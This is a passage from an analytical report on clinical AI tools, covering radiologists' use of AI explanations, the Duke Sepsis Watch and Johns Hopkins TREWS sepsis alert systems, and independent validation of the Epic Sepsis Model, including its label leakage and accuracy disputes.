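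In breast imaging, the harder question was whether a spot was malignant, and a triangle does little to help a radiologist who has already seen the spot and judged it harmless. A bone age is a single number, which gives the radiologist no particular place on the X-ray to re-examine. This explanation fits all three departments and overlaps with the researchers' own point about reducing uncertainty.

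Workload explains the differences between the departments less well. It was heaviest in the breast department, where one extra minute per patient would have added more than an hour and a half to the day. But the bone age radiologists also made little use of their tool, though they did fewer than ten of these assessments a day. The chest department was busy too, with one member describing "a mad rush" to finish the day's cases.

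### Do explanations lead to more checking?

Lebovitz and colleagues expected explanations to make checking easier without necessarily making radiologists more willing to do it. Later studies have tested parts of this expectation, all in simulations.

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues asked 92 radiologists to read 15 pairs of mammograms with advice from what they believed was a real AI. The researchers had written the advice and made 27 percent of it wrong. In the part of the study that varied the explanations, one group saw only the advice, another could also open a heatmap (a coloured saliency map), and a third could open the heatmap and a chart of case attributes such as the shape and density of a mass.

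The radiologists opened the heatmap in 83 percent of the cases where they had one, but looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9 percent. The explanations did not significantly affect the time they spent or the mistakes they made. Across the whole study, 78 percent of their decisions were correct when the advice was correct, and 28 percent when it was wrong. Most participants read few mammograms in their normal work, so specialists might have done better.

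Ewals and colleagues studied lung scans, the area where Urbanside's radiologists did check the AI's results. Twenty doctors from seven Dutch hospitals, nearly all of them radiologists or trainees, assessed seven scans each, first alone and then with AI advice. For half of the doctors, the advice included a description of each nodule's size, solidity, margins and location. The description did not affect how often they revised their assessments.

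The explanations lowered participants' trust in the system. Some noticed that nodules with similar descriptions had received different cancer risks, and they wanted to know why. The researchers acknowledge that this loss of trust might have been appropriate. However, the descriptions came from two expert radiologists, not from the model, so the inconsistency may be partly due to the experiment's design.

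Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*. They gave six breast radiologists 200 mammograms, some with deliberately misleading AI advice. The radiologists showed automation bias, a tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice, in 36.1 percent of the misleading cases without heatmaps and about 17 percent with them. According to *AI can mislead radiologists*, AuntMinnieEurope's news report on the study, the radiologists worked first unaided, then with AI, then with AI plus heatmaps, in rounds at least a month apart. Since the heatmaps came last, some of the improvement may have come from practice with the AI or familiarity with the cases.

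A heatmap may also fail to show what a radiologist would check. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, a study of suspicious breast lesions, found that heatmaps alone did not improve accuracy. They mostly highlighted the border between the tumour and the surrounding tissue, while the radiologists examined features of the lesion itself. The AI's degree of certainty had the most influence on the radiologists' willingness to change a diagnosis.

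Radiologists do say they want explanations. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports that ten UK specialists who staged lung cancers with a simulated AI were more willing to adopt it with any of three types of explanation than without one. They rated the explanations useful for confirming or challenging the AI's advice. Like the doctors surveyed in MYCIN's day, they were rating a system they did not have to use at work.

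### Newer breast tools

Researchers have since studied other AI tools in working radiology departments, including a chest CT tool in Brisbane, but nobody appears to have repeated the three-department comparison with newer tools. The 2026 review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* notes that most studies still evaluate algorithms in isolation rather than in radiologists' daily work.

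Newer breast imaging studies suggest that radiologists now give AI marks more attention than Urbanside's radiologists did. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes an experiment led by Jessie Gommers of Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands. Radiologists with AI support spent more time looking at the areas the AI had flagged and less on the rest of the breast.

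The drawback is that radiologists may overlook what the AI has missed. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a test with 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI had missed a cancer. In such cases, radiologists' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 39 percent with the AI's advice and 71 percent without it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They also spent less time looking at those cases when they had the AI's advice.

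Urbanside's breast radiologists insisted that the absence of a mark from the tool would never reassure them. This may be partly because they read each mammogram before opening the tool's result. In the older research that Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues review, detection software did more harm when radiologists could see its marks from the start.

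## Two hospital-built sepsis systems, at Duke and Johns Hopkins

The lung radiologists at Urbanside could settle a disagreement with their tool by looking more closely at the scan. Doctors who suspect sepsis have no such decisive evidence, because no single test confirms it. Sepsis is an abnormal reaction to infection that can lead to organ failure, and it kills more patients in US hospitals than any other cause. Medical bodies publish competing definitions, and experts who review the same patient records often disagree about who had sepsis.

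Two American university health systems built software to warn of sepsis early, and both had it in daily use by the end of 2018. Sepsis Watch, at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, gave no reasons for its scores, while TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System from Johns Hopkins in Maryland, gave some. Both teams have described their systems in unusual detail, so most of the evidence comes from the people who built them.

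### How Sepsis Watch worked

Duke's earlier alert for deteriorating patients produced a pop-up more than 100 times a day for some patients, and clinicians cancelled 86 percent of the notifications. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) describes how front-line doctors then proposed a new attempt. They thought that most failures in sepsis care came after someone had spotted the illness, when staff lost track of the treatment.

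That treatment is demanding. Since 2015 the federal agency that runs Medicare has required hospitals to report how often they complete a set of steps called SEP-1, some due within three hours and others within six. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) reports Duke's results for the six months to August 2018. Of 1,377 patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department, 51 percent received antibiotics, a blood culture and a test for lactate, an acid that builds up when tissues are short of oxygen, within three hours. Just under 9 percent of the 1,377 died in the hospital.

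The team trained its model on about 42,000 past hospital stays at Duke. Some inputs stay fixed during a stay, such as age and existing illnesses, while others change, such as blood pressure, laboratory results and drugs given. Because the changing inputs arrive at irregular times, a multitask Gaussian process first fits plausible curves through the readings to supply a value for every hour. A recurrent neural network then processes the hours in order, carrying a running summary from each to the next. Every hour it produces a number between 0 and 1, meant to be the chance that the patient will meet the criteria for sepsis within four hours. The first live version left out the Gaussian process because doing so saved a lot of engineering and reduced accuracy only slightly.

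The output went to a rapid response nurse, whose team attends to deteriorating patients anywhere in the hospital. The nurse's tablet showed a coloured card for each patient in the emergency department. Yellow meant low risk, orange medium, and red a score above 60 percent. A black card meant that the patient already met Duke's criteria for sepsis, which a separate program checked every five minutes. The nurse phoned the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge of the patient, about every red or black card. If the physician agreed that the patient had sepsis, the nurse tracked the treatment steps until they were complete.

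At the 60 percent threshold, the model's positive predictive value was 20 percent, meaning that about 20 of every 100 calls about red cards concerned a patient who had sepsis. If the score were a true probability, at least 60 would have. The score works for ranking patients, but a nurse who took it for a patient's actual chance of sepsis would overestimate that chance at least threefold.

With four wrong alerts for every correct one, the system does not look much more accurate than a pop-up that clinicians cancelled 86 percent of the time, although they may have cancelled some correct alerts. The larger improvement was that it interrupted staff less often. The team agreed on a limit of four high-risk alerts an hour for the one nurse on duty. In a department with about 200 visits a day, the system produced about 7 red cards and 14 black ones daily. If 20 percent of red cards are correct, one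 or two of the 7 are real cases.

By these figures, about two thirds of the flagged patients had black cards, which came from a checklist that anyone could read. The neural network, the opaque part of the system, flagged the rest. The split is rough because some patients must have had a red card first and a black one later.

### Why Duke set explanations aside

Duke's clinical leaders wanted a high positive predictive value and were willing to give up interpretability to get it. The team accepted this partly because SEP-1 prescribes the same steps whatever infection caused the sepsis, so knowing the cause would not change the treatment. Experts also disagree on what sepsis is, so there is no settled definition to check an explanation against. Methods for explaining recurrent networks were emerging, but the team judged that clinicians could not reliably follow how such a model gets from its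 inputs to its output.

Sendak and colleagues also argue, more generally, that doctors act every day on laboratory results without knowing how the analyser works, because knowing how often a test is wrong is enough. The paper's title comes from a team member's remark that the human body is itself a black box, meaning that doctors often treat illnesses whose mechanisms nobody fully understands.

The laboratory comparison is the best of these arguments, though the team recognized that doctors can trust laboratories because regulators check them. Hospitals' own prediction models had almost no such oversight, so Duke had to check its model itself. The argument from standard treatment is weaker. It shows that a doctor can treat sepsis without knowing what caused it, but the physician on the phone still had to decide whether the patient had sepsis. Four in five red cards were wrong, so a reason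 for the flag could well have helped with that decision.

It is also unclear how much accuracy Duke would have lost by using an interpretable model. *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis* (2020) compares Duke's model with a random forest, two kinds of regression and three bedside scores. Duke's model caught more cases early than any of them on the hospital's past records, but the comparison did not include the newer additive models, which had matched the opaque methods on pneumonia.

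### What the team used instead

Duke focused on showing that the model worked at Duke. It first tested the model on patients held out of the 2014 and 2015 training data, where the AUC was 0.88, and then on emergency visits from March to August 2018, where it was 0.94. The AUC was probably higher for the emergency visits because most people who come to an emergency department plainly do not have sepsis, which makes ranking them easier.

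The team put such figures on a one-page sheet called Model Facts, which it designed with clinicians and modelled partly on medicine labels. The sheet is very good model documentation, covering what the model predicts, how the team tested it and how to use it. It also includes warnings. The model's output is not a diagnosis, and nobody should use the model in intensive care without further testing, because it was not trained on patients there. Other hospitals should test it on local data first, and any hospital should stop using it if staff raise concerns or its accuracy slips. Another warning is that the model is not interpretable and provides no rationale for a high score.

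For three months before launch, the model ran in a silent period, scoring real patients while only a few clinicians who had helped design the system could see the results. Clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases after a 72-hour delay to check whether the threshold was sensible, with instructions to contact the treating team if a patient seemed to need immediate help. The silent period also revealed problems that old records could not, such as changes in how the hospital formatted its data.

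Sepsis Watch went live on November 5, 2018. A governance committee of nursing, medical, IT and administrative leaders met every month to hear complaints, review cases that staff had missed or treated late, and approve changes. The team had registered a clinical study in advance, set targets for it, and openly discussed switching the system off if it missed them. A data safety monitoring board oversaw the study. The team describes the board as external, and it was separate from the project team, but its members included the hospital's chief nursing officer, who had already met the team about the nurses' part in the project.

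The Sepsis Watch team found that statistics convinced executives, while nurses and doctors cared more about individual patients, so it presented cases the model had caught hours early and cases it had got wrong. Clinicians with no IT role promoted the system to their colleagues as home-grown. The team called the system a "tool" and never used the term "artificial intelligence" in its presentations.

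Sendak and colleagues put the staff time at about 8,000 hours, or roughly four people working full time for a year, not counting the students and trainees who helped. The hospital's record software could not run the model, so Duke also had to build its own connections to pull patient data every five minutes.

### The phone calls

The design depended on rapid response nurses phoning senior emergency physicians about patients the nurses had not seen. The nurses had rarely dealt with emergency physicians before, and they had no authority to diagnose or treat sepsis.

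Sandhu (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians in early 2019. Four of the fifteen had helped to develop the system, and several of the study's co-authors were named inventors of the model, which Duke had licensed to the company Cohere Med, so the sample may lean towards favourable views. The nurses were positive and said their trust had grown as they saw the system assess patients correctly. The physicians were less positive, saying that they thought about sepsis all the time anyway and that each call interrupted their work, often without giving them new information. Two of one physician's patients had gone to intensive care without any call.

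Another physician complained that Sepsis Watch called an hour after every blood culture order, and took this to mean that the algorithm gave blood cultures too much weight. The complaint had some basis. The team's definition of sepsis required a blood culture order, two signs of inflammation and evidence of a failing organ, so ordering the culture could be the last item needed to turn a card black. The model's inputs also included steps clinicians take when they already suspect sepsis, such as measuring lactate and giving antibiotics, because these had improved its accuracy. Some of the calls must have told physicians what they already suspected. A list of reasons on the screen would have made this obvious and might well have lowered their trust.

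Some physicians did ask why the system rated a patient who did not look septic as high risk. The nurses could not tell them, because the colour of the card was the only information they had. Nurses thought that physicians often missed the point of a prediction, which was to let them act before the patient looked ill.

The nurses responded by making their own case to the physicians. Before calling, they read the patient's full record, including the history, test results and emergency staff's notes. One nurse said she would give her name, say the patient had come up as high risk, mention his cough and the tests already done, and ask whether the doctor was thinking of sepsis. The designers had not planned this step. Although it could not show why the model had flagged a patient, it gave physicians much of what they were missing by explaining why the patient might have sepsis.

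The nurses deferred to the physicians' rank on these calls, and asked questions rather than giving instructions. They checked whether it was a good time, saved up several patients for one call, and avoided calling at a change of shift. If the physician was not worried, they did not press. One nurse said she did not argue because "They are the physician" and she was only looking at a screen. Another thought an emergency doctor would not like being told to start antibiotics by someone the doctor had never met. Early on, some physicians asked whether the calls were about lawsuits, since a record that they had declined to treat might count against them later.

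Physicians still preferred the calls to pop-ups, which they said they tended to ignore. Some admitted that after a call they watched the patient more closely or ordered tests sooner, even when they did not believe the score. But the nurses felt uncomfortable calling with little information, so they often waited for more results, such as blood tests, to arrive in the record. This delay used up some of the time gained by the model's early warning.

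Duke's project included an anthropologist, Madeleine Clare Elish, who had separate funding and did her own interviews and observation. She and Elizabeth Watkins later wrote *Repairing Innovation* (2020), a report for the research institute Data & Society. They call what the nurses did "repair work" because a new system disrupts the routines around it and somebody has to mend them. At Duke, this took tact and careful timing as well as clinical reasoning, and the original plan included little of it. Sendak and colleagues, including Elish, similarly conclude that a model's output may not need an explanation but a clinical decision does, and that getting from the output to the decision takes a lot of work.

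After the interviews, the team stopped requiring calls to physicians who had already started treatment or clearly ruled out sepsis. It also made the graphs of each patient's risk over time less prominent.

### What TREWS showed clinicians

TREWS alerted clinicians on screen, without a nurse phoning them. An icon appeared in the treating clinician's list of patients, and clicking it opened a page inside the patient's electronic record. A physician could use that page to confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until more information came in, and to order treatment. Nurses had a section for their own assessment.

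*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes the explanation on the page. The page listed the model's input measurements with the patient's values and starred the ones that mattered most, but it did not rank them or give a number for how much each had contributed.

To choose the stars, the developers took one input at a time, replaced the patient's value with the population average, and recorded how far the predicted risk moved:

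$$I_i = \bigl|\,f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ set to its average})\,\bigr|$$

Here *f(x)* is the risk the model predicts for the patient, and the inputs with the largest *I* get stars. This is a feature attribution, but simpler than the Shapley value. In the invented pneumonia score from earlier, the patient's risk was 30 percent, against 14 percent with only the urea known and 16 percent with only the age known. If replacing a value with the average has the same effect as not knowing it, age scores 30 − 14 = 16 and urea scores 30 − 16 = 14. These add up to 30, although the patient's risk is only 20 points above average, because the part of the risk that comes from the combination of age and urea is counted twice.

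Because TREWS displayed only stars, nobody could be misled by adding up the shares. But the stars did not show how much a value changed the risk, or even in which direction, since the formula would also pick out a very reassuring result. Clinicians saw a summary of the relevant data with a few items marked.

The decision to delay alerts probably mattered as much. Such systems were originally meant to predict sepsis before anyone could see it. After feedback from clinicians and the hospital's quality and safety staff, the developers made TREWS wait to send an alert until there was some indicator of organ dysfunction. Physicians got less warning, but when they received an alert they could usually find something wrong with the patient.

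### How clinicians used it

Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses at a 285-bed community hospital between October 2018 and April 2019. Most could not say how TREWS differed from the alert it replaced, a checklist that popped up repeatedly for the same patient. Some wrongly believed that TREWS also just checked whether readings had crossed fixed limits.

This did not trouble them much. Some were curious about the model, but they did not think understanding its logic in a particular case would change their decision. They also had little time to explore features such as the stars. They trusted the system because they had seen it work on their own patients, colleagues and department heads had recommended it, and they knew how the developers had tested it. One emergency physician wanted to see whether the patients in the validation study resembled his or her own, which is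 a request for model documentation.

Several of them also feared that colleagues would stop assessing patients for themselves, and several feared that regulators would use such systems to force standard treatment on patients who did not need it. They said that before acting on an alert for a patient who had no symptoms yet, they would want either evidence from a clinical trial or the experience of dismissing an alert and then finding that the patient had sepsis.

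Over two years at five Johns Hopkins hospitals, TREWS screened 469,419 patient encounters and raised 31,591 alerts. Physicians or other qualified staff entered an evaluation for 89 percent of the alerts, and for 73 percent within three hours. Henry and colleagues note that for most such systems, users respond to between 6 and 45 percent of alerts unless the hospital employs dedicated staff to do it.

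However, clinicians dismissed most of the alerts they evaluated, confirming sepsis in only 38 percent. When the researchers later applied their criteria to the records, they found that 8,033 of the flagged patients had sepsis, or about one alert in four. That is not far from Duke's one in five, although the two teams defined sepsis differently and Duke's figure applies only to red cards. TREWS was not dramatically more accurate than Duke's system, and clinicians did not have good reason to follow it without checking.

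Working in the emergency department and having recently dealt with another TREWS alert had the strongest influence on whether staff evaluated an alert promptly. Each made prompt evaluation about 22 percent more likely. Familiarity seems to have mattered more than any characteristic of the patient.

### Did TREWS save lives?

Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes*, followed 590,736 patients at the five hospitals and focused on 6,877 with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients were less likely to die in the hospital if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the difference was 3.3 percentage points, or 18.7 percent in relative terms, which implies a little over 14 deaths per 100 patients instead of nearly 18. In the adoption data, patients whose alerts were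 confirmed promptly also had antibiotics ordered almost two hours sooner.

The study compared patients who all had an alert, grouped by how their doctors responded, and it was not randomized. Doctors react faster when sepsis is obvious. In the adoption data, they were more likely to dismiss a correct alert if the patient lacked the typical symptoms or was severely ill in other ways, and such patients might die more often with or without TREWS. Adams and colleagues adjusted for the severity they could measure, but they could not adjust for what was missing from the records. The study is good evidence that patients did better when doctors acted promptly on a correct alert, but it can't show how many of those doctors would have acted just as promptly without one.

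The researchers also had a financial interest. Suchi Saria, who led the work, founded and holds equity in Bayesian Health, a company that licenses the technology. Under the licence, Saria, Henry and the university are entitled to a share of the revenue. They disclosed this, and such arrangements are common when a university invention becomes a product, but an independent group has more reason to publish a disappointing result.

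### Did the explanations make a difference?

| | Sepsis Watch | TREWS |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the alert | A nurse elsewhere in the hospital, who phones the physician | The treating clinicians, in the patient's record |
| When it appears | Score above 60%, or criteria for sepsis already met | High risk, once there is a sign of organ dysfunction |
| Reasons given | None | Inputs and their values, with the most influential starred |
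| Alerts that were correct | About 20% of red cards | About 25% |
| Interviews | 15 clinicians | 20 clinicians |
| Evidence on patients | A study registered before launch | Lower mortality when clinicians confirmed alerts promptly; not randomized |

Clinicians at both hospitals used the systems, so a hospital can get an unexplained sepsis model into daily work. The comparison supports few other conclusions. The TREWS group's own evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. Its study of adoption at five hospitals suggested that showing the context of an alert, rather than presenting a "black box", may have helped. In the interviews, clinicians who saw that context said they could have done without an explanation of the model's reasoning. Neither study tested whether the context increased adoption, which would have required showing the stars to some clinicians and not to others.

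The interviews still deserve some weight because these clinicians, unlike the doctors surveyed in 1980, had worked with a real system for at least six months. But people do not always know what influences them. A page that collects the relevant results saves a physician from looking them up, and one who glances at it and agrees may not think of this as using an explanation.

Physicians asked for reasons at Duke but hardly missed them at Johns Hopkins, which may be largely because of when the alerts appeared and who received them. A red card at Duke could appear while the patient still looked well, and it reached the physician through someone who could not see the patient either. TREWS sent alerts only once there was something to find, and it sent them to the people treating the patient. They could check an alert much as the lung radiologists checked a circle on a scan, so they had less need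 to know how the model had arrived at it. This would also explain why the Johns Hopkins clinicians wanted more evidence before acting on a patient without symptoms.

That is a guess based on two hospitals that differed in many other ways. One was a teaching hospital with more than 1,000 beds and the other a community hospital. Their similarities may matter more. At both, clinicians helped shape the system, developers were available to answer questions, and staff had disliked the previous alert. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary that praises TREWS, credits much of its success to the involvement of clinicians. Sepsis Watch also involved clinicians, but it gave no explanations. Neither project failed, so it is impossible to tell which of these features a hospital could safely leave out. Elsewhere, opacity is one reason some clinicians distrust sepsis alerts,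 along with frequent false alarms, alert fatigue and complexity, according to *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a 2025 review.

### Duke's results and a test in Ohio

Duke registered a study that would compare patients before and after the launch. The main outcome was how often staff completed the SEP-1 steps, and deaths were a secondary outcome. The team had considered randomizing, but feared that the same few trained nurses would treat both groups much alike. Sendak and colleagues reported only the figures from before the launch and said that the analysis was under way. The Model Facts sheet includes a statement that the workflow had improved completion of the steps, but gives no numbers, and it lists the model's accuracy in live use as "TBD".

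Later writers have overstated the evidence for Sepsis Watch. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a 2025 review, claims that the system improved treatment, citing the 62 percent of patients who received antibiotics within three hours. But that was the rate before Sepsis Watch existed. The case for the Duke system therefore rests on the accuracy of its model and the willingness of its nurses to use it. It has even less evidence of an effect on patients than TREWS, whose own evidence is weak.

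Duke extended Sepsis Watch to its two community hospitals in June 2019. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the model would work elsewhere, using records of 205,005 visits to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. Several of the researchers had built the original model. According to the Model Facts sheet, a hospital new to the model should do this kind of local validation first. Because the study used old records, it could test only how well the model ranked patients, not the phone calls nurses make when using the system.

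In STAT News' *This Ohio Health System Tested an AI Tool to Predict Sepsis* (2025), Gary Weissman, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, says the IT staff would still have to rebuild the data connections, because live patient data are totally different from stored records. Clinical leaders would then have to decide who receives an alert and how to respond to a red card. Without a lot of money, which community systems seldom have, it is hard to prove that the alerts change anything for patients.

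None of these papers shows whether Duke or Johns Hopkins still runs its system in 2026. The published figures on TREWS use end in March 2020, and the last recorded expansion of Sepsis Watch was in 2019. Most hospitals would not have spent 8,000 hours building their own sepsis model, and many already had one from Epic available in their record software.

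## The Epic Sepsis Model and the role of the record vendor

Epic Systems makes both the most widely discussed sepsis model in the United States and the record software that the model runs in. Epic had 42 percent of the US acute care market in 2024, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which gives adult patients a score from 0 to 100 and updates it several times an hour. A hospital that already used Epic's record software did not have to choose a product or build data connections as Duke had. By 2021 hundreds of US hospitals were using the model, though independent researchers had barely tested it.

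### A simple formula that outsiders could not see

The first version was a penalized logistic regression, as Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, confirm. This is close to the kind of model that the Pittsburgh pneumonia researchers preferred to a neural network. "Penalized" describes the training. In one common form, the computer looks for the weights β that minimize

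$$-\log L(\beta) + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

The first term is small when the weights fit the training records well. The second grows with the size of the weights, and λ sets how much size counts, so inputs that add little end up with weights at or near zero. Whichever penalty Epic used, the result is a list of inputs, each with a weight. Explaining such a score doesn't require SHAP, because multiplying each weight by the patient's value for that input gives the input's contribution to the log odds.

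The model was therefore opaque because it was proprietary. According to MedCity News (2021), Epic said that year that the full formula and inputs were available to administrators at its customers. Gulf News Blog (2021), summarizing an investigation by the health news site STAT, reports that researchers at Epic hospitals could not disclose proprietary information and might worry about damaging their employer's relationship with the company if they published bad results. So a hospital could look at the formula but could not easily discuss its details publicly with other hospitals. Giving administrators access also did little to help a nurse understand why an alert had appeared.

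### Michigan's test

Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, had licensed the model. Karandeep Singh, a physician and researcher there, was chairing a new committee on machine learning and had become curious about vendors that disclosed little about their tools, according to the trade magazine Healthcare Innovation. Singh and colleagues compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and published the results in June 2021.

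Epic's information sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model, but the Michigan team measured 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7 percent. At the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 patients, or 18 percent of the total, but missed 1,709 of those with sepsis.

The number of patients whom staff would have to evaluate to find one case follows from these counts:

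- sepsis cases flagged: 2,552 − 1,709 = 843
- share of flagged patients who had sepsis: 843 ÷ 6,971 = 12 percent
- patients evaluated per case: 6,971 ÷ 843 = 8.3, or about 8

Healthcare Innovation reported 15, which doesn't fit the counts. The figure of 8 is also generous, because it assumes that staff evaluate each patient once, at the first alert, and counts sepsis at any later point in the stay as a success. If staff instead re-evaluated patients every time the score was above the threshold, to find those who would develop sepsis within four hours, they would need 109 evaluations per case.

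A stricter test counts only the patients whose treatment an alert might have sped up. Of the 843 flagged patients with sepsis, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, meaning before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. Staff would have had to evaluate 38 flagged patients (6,971 ÷ 183) to find one of them. Doctors also gave timely antibiotics to 60 percent of the sepsis patients whom the model missed, leaving roughly 680 who were treated late. The model therefore flagged only about one in five of the patients who most needed an alert.

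Singh attributed much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures to the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explained that Epic had used billing codes to identify sepsis cases, although hospitals bill differently, and had counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, since the two sides defined and timed sepsis differently. That is fair, but hospitals buy an early warning system to learn about sepsis before their clinicians intervene.

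Later work showed that one hospital's result did not generalize to others. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and more patients had cancer or several illnesses. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports external AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for the first version. Conditions could also change within a hospital. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a jump in sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic, when the hospitals had fewer patients because they had cancelled elective surgery.

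### Scores that followed the doctors' suspicion

The first version used antibiotics as an input, which doctors order when they already suspect an infection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient's other readings give a 5 percent risk and that an antibiotic order adds 1.5 to the log odds. When the doctor places the order, the odds go from 0.053 to 0.236, and the risk from 5 to 19 percent. The patient hasn't changed, and the doctor learns nothing from the higher score. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the outcome being predicted gets into the inputs.

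Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect in 77,582 Michigan hospital stays from 2018 to 2020. They calculated the model's accuracy three times, using an earlier cutoff for its scores each time. The third calculation excluded every score that came after a doctor had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

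| Scores counted | AUC | Alerts that were correct | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Until the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In 85 percent of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered one of these before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The model performed best after doctors had placed the order, and its predictions before then were no better than chance.

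Leakage probably doesn't account for the whole fall. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no information about doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, so part of the difficulty is that hospitals know little about a patient early on. The method may also have slightly understated both models' performance, because it took each patient's highest score, and patients who never developed sepsis could have had days to reach a high one.

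The first row of the table matters to any hospital that tests a model on its own records. A hospital that only compared scores with final diagnoses would have got 0.87 and might have been satisfied. Reading the formula would have helped, since anyone who saw antibiotics among the inputs could have guessed the problem, much as the Pittsburgh team spotted asthma. But the hospital would have needed records with accurate times to measure how much of the accuracy depended on it.

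### Epic's replies

Epic disputed the 2021 study, arguing that Michigan had set a low threshold for alerts, which would produce more false ones, and that the researchers had skipped the fine-tuning a hospital must do before using the model. It also pointed to a preprint from the University of Colorado's health system, where the model was more accurate than the warning score already in use.

The point about the threshold is weak. Michigan's hospital operations committee had chosen 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts, but the model would have missed more than the 67 percent of cases it already missed. When discussing a later study, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that a threshold above what most of its customers used would make alerts less timely. The AUC measures how well a model ranks patients across all thresholds, so changing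 the threshold could not have raised it from 0.63.

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model left hospitals little to tune. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's coefficients as static, which suggests that a hospital could adjust the threshold and decide who received alerts but could not refit the weights to its own patients.

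Epic began work on a new sepsis model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper, and released it in 2022. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, company documents show that Epic recommended training the model on a hospital's own data before clinical use and adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins.

### The second version

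The new model uses gradient-boosted trees, which add up the results of many small decision trees. Nobody can read such a model like a list of weights, so Epic replaced a model that was opaque only because it was private with one that is also technically opaque. Epic makes full details of how it developed the new model available to customers.

Wong and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2021 study, tested the new version in 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems in Michigan, Oregon, Georgia and Ohio. The old version kept running silently, so they could compare the two on the same patients.

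| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Penalized logistic regression | Gradient-boosted trees |
| Readable by a person? | Yes, with access to the formula | No |
| Weights or trees | Same at every hospital | Trained on the hospital's own records |
| AUC at the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Correct alerts, if set to catch 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |
| Organizations using it, May 2025 (Dutta and colleagues) | 125 | 78 |

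The second version did better than the first at every site and threshold. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90, so it does more than repeat what doctors have already noticed. Its performance is the clearest evidence in the Epic case against assuming that a trustworthy model must be readable. But the improvement can't be credited to the switch to a tree-based model alone, because Epic changed the training data and the definition of sepsis at the same time.

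Most alerts are still false. At the setting in the table, staff would evaluate about four to eight patients for each sepsis case they found and still miss 40 percent of cases. The score that caught 60 percent of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or hardly any. The study also left out 10 to 30 percent of sepsis patients, depending on the site, because they met the criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on scores from that period.

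The figures may slightly overstate the model's performance. A patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors ordered a culture and antibiotics, and an alert could prompt those orders. Wong and colleagues saw no rise in the recorded rate of sepsis after the switch, so a large effect of this kind is unlikely.

Dutta and colleagues tested the second version at Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital system in Massachusetts, before deciding whether to use it. They trained it on about 250,000 local encounters, then ran it for more than five months in 2024 without showing clinicians the scores. The AUC of those scores across the same 198,494 encounters was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. The highest came from the definition based on SEP-1, the federal measure of sepsis care.

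Two thirds of those encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and such patients are easy to rank below someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the group in which a doctor would most want help, the middle figure was 0.75 rather than 0.89.

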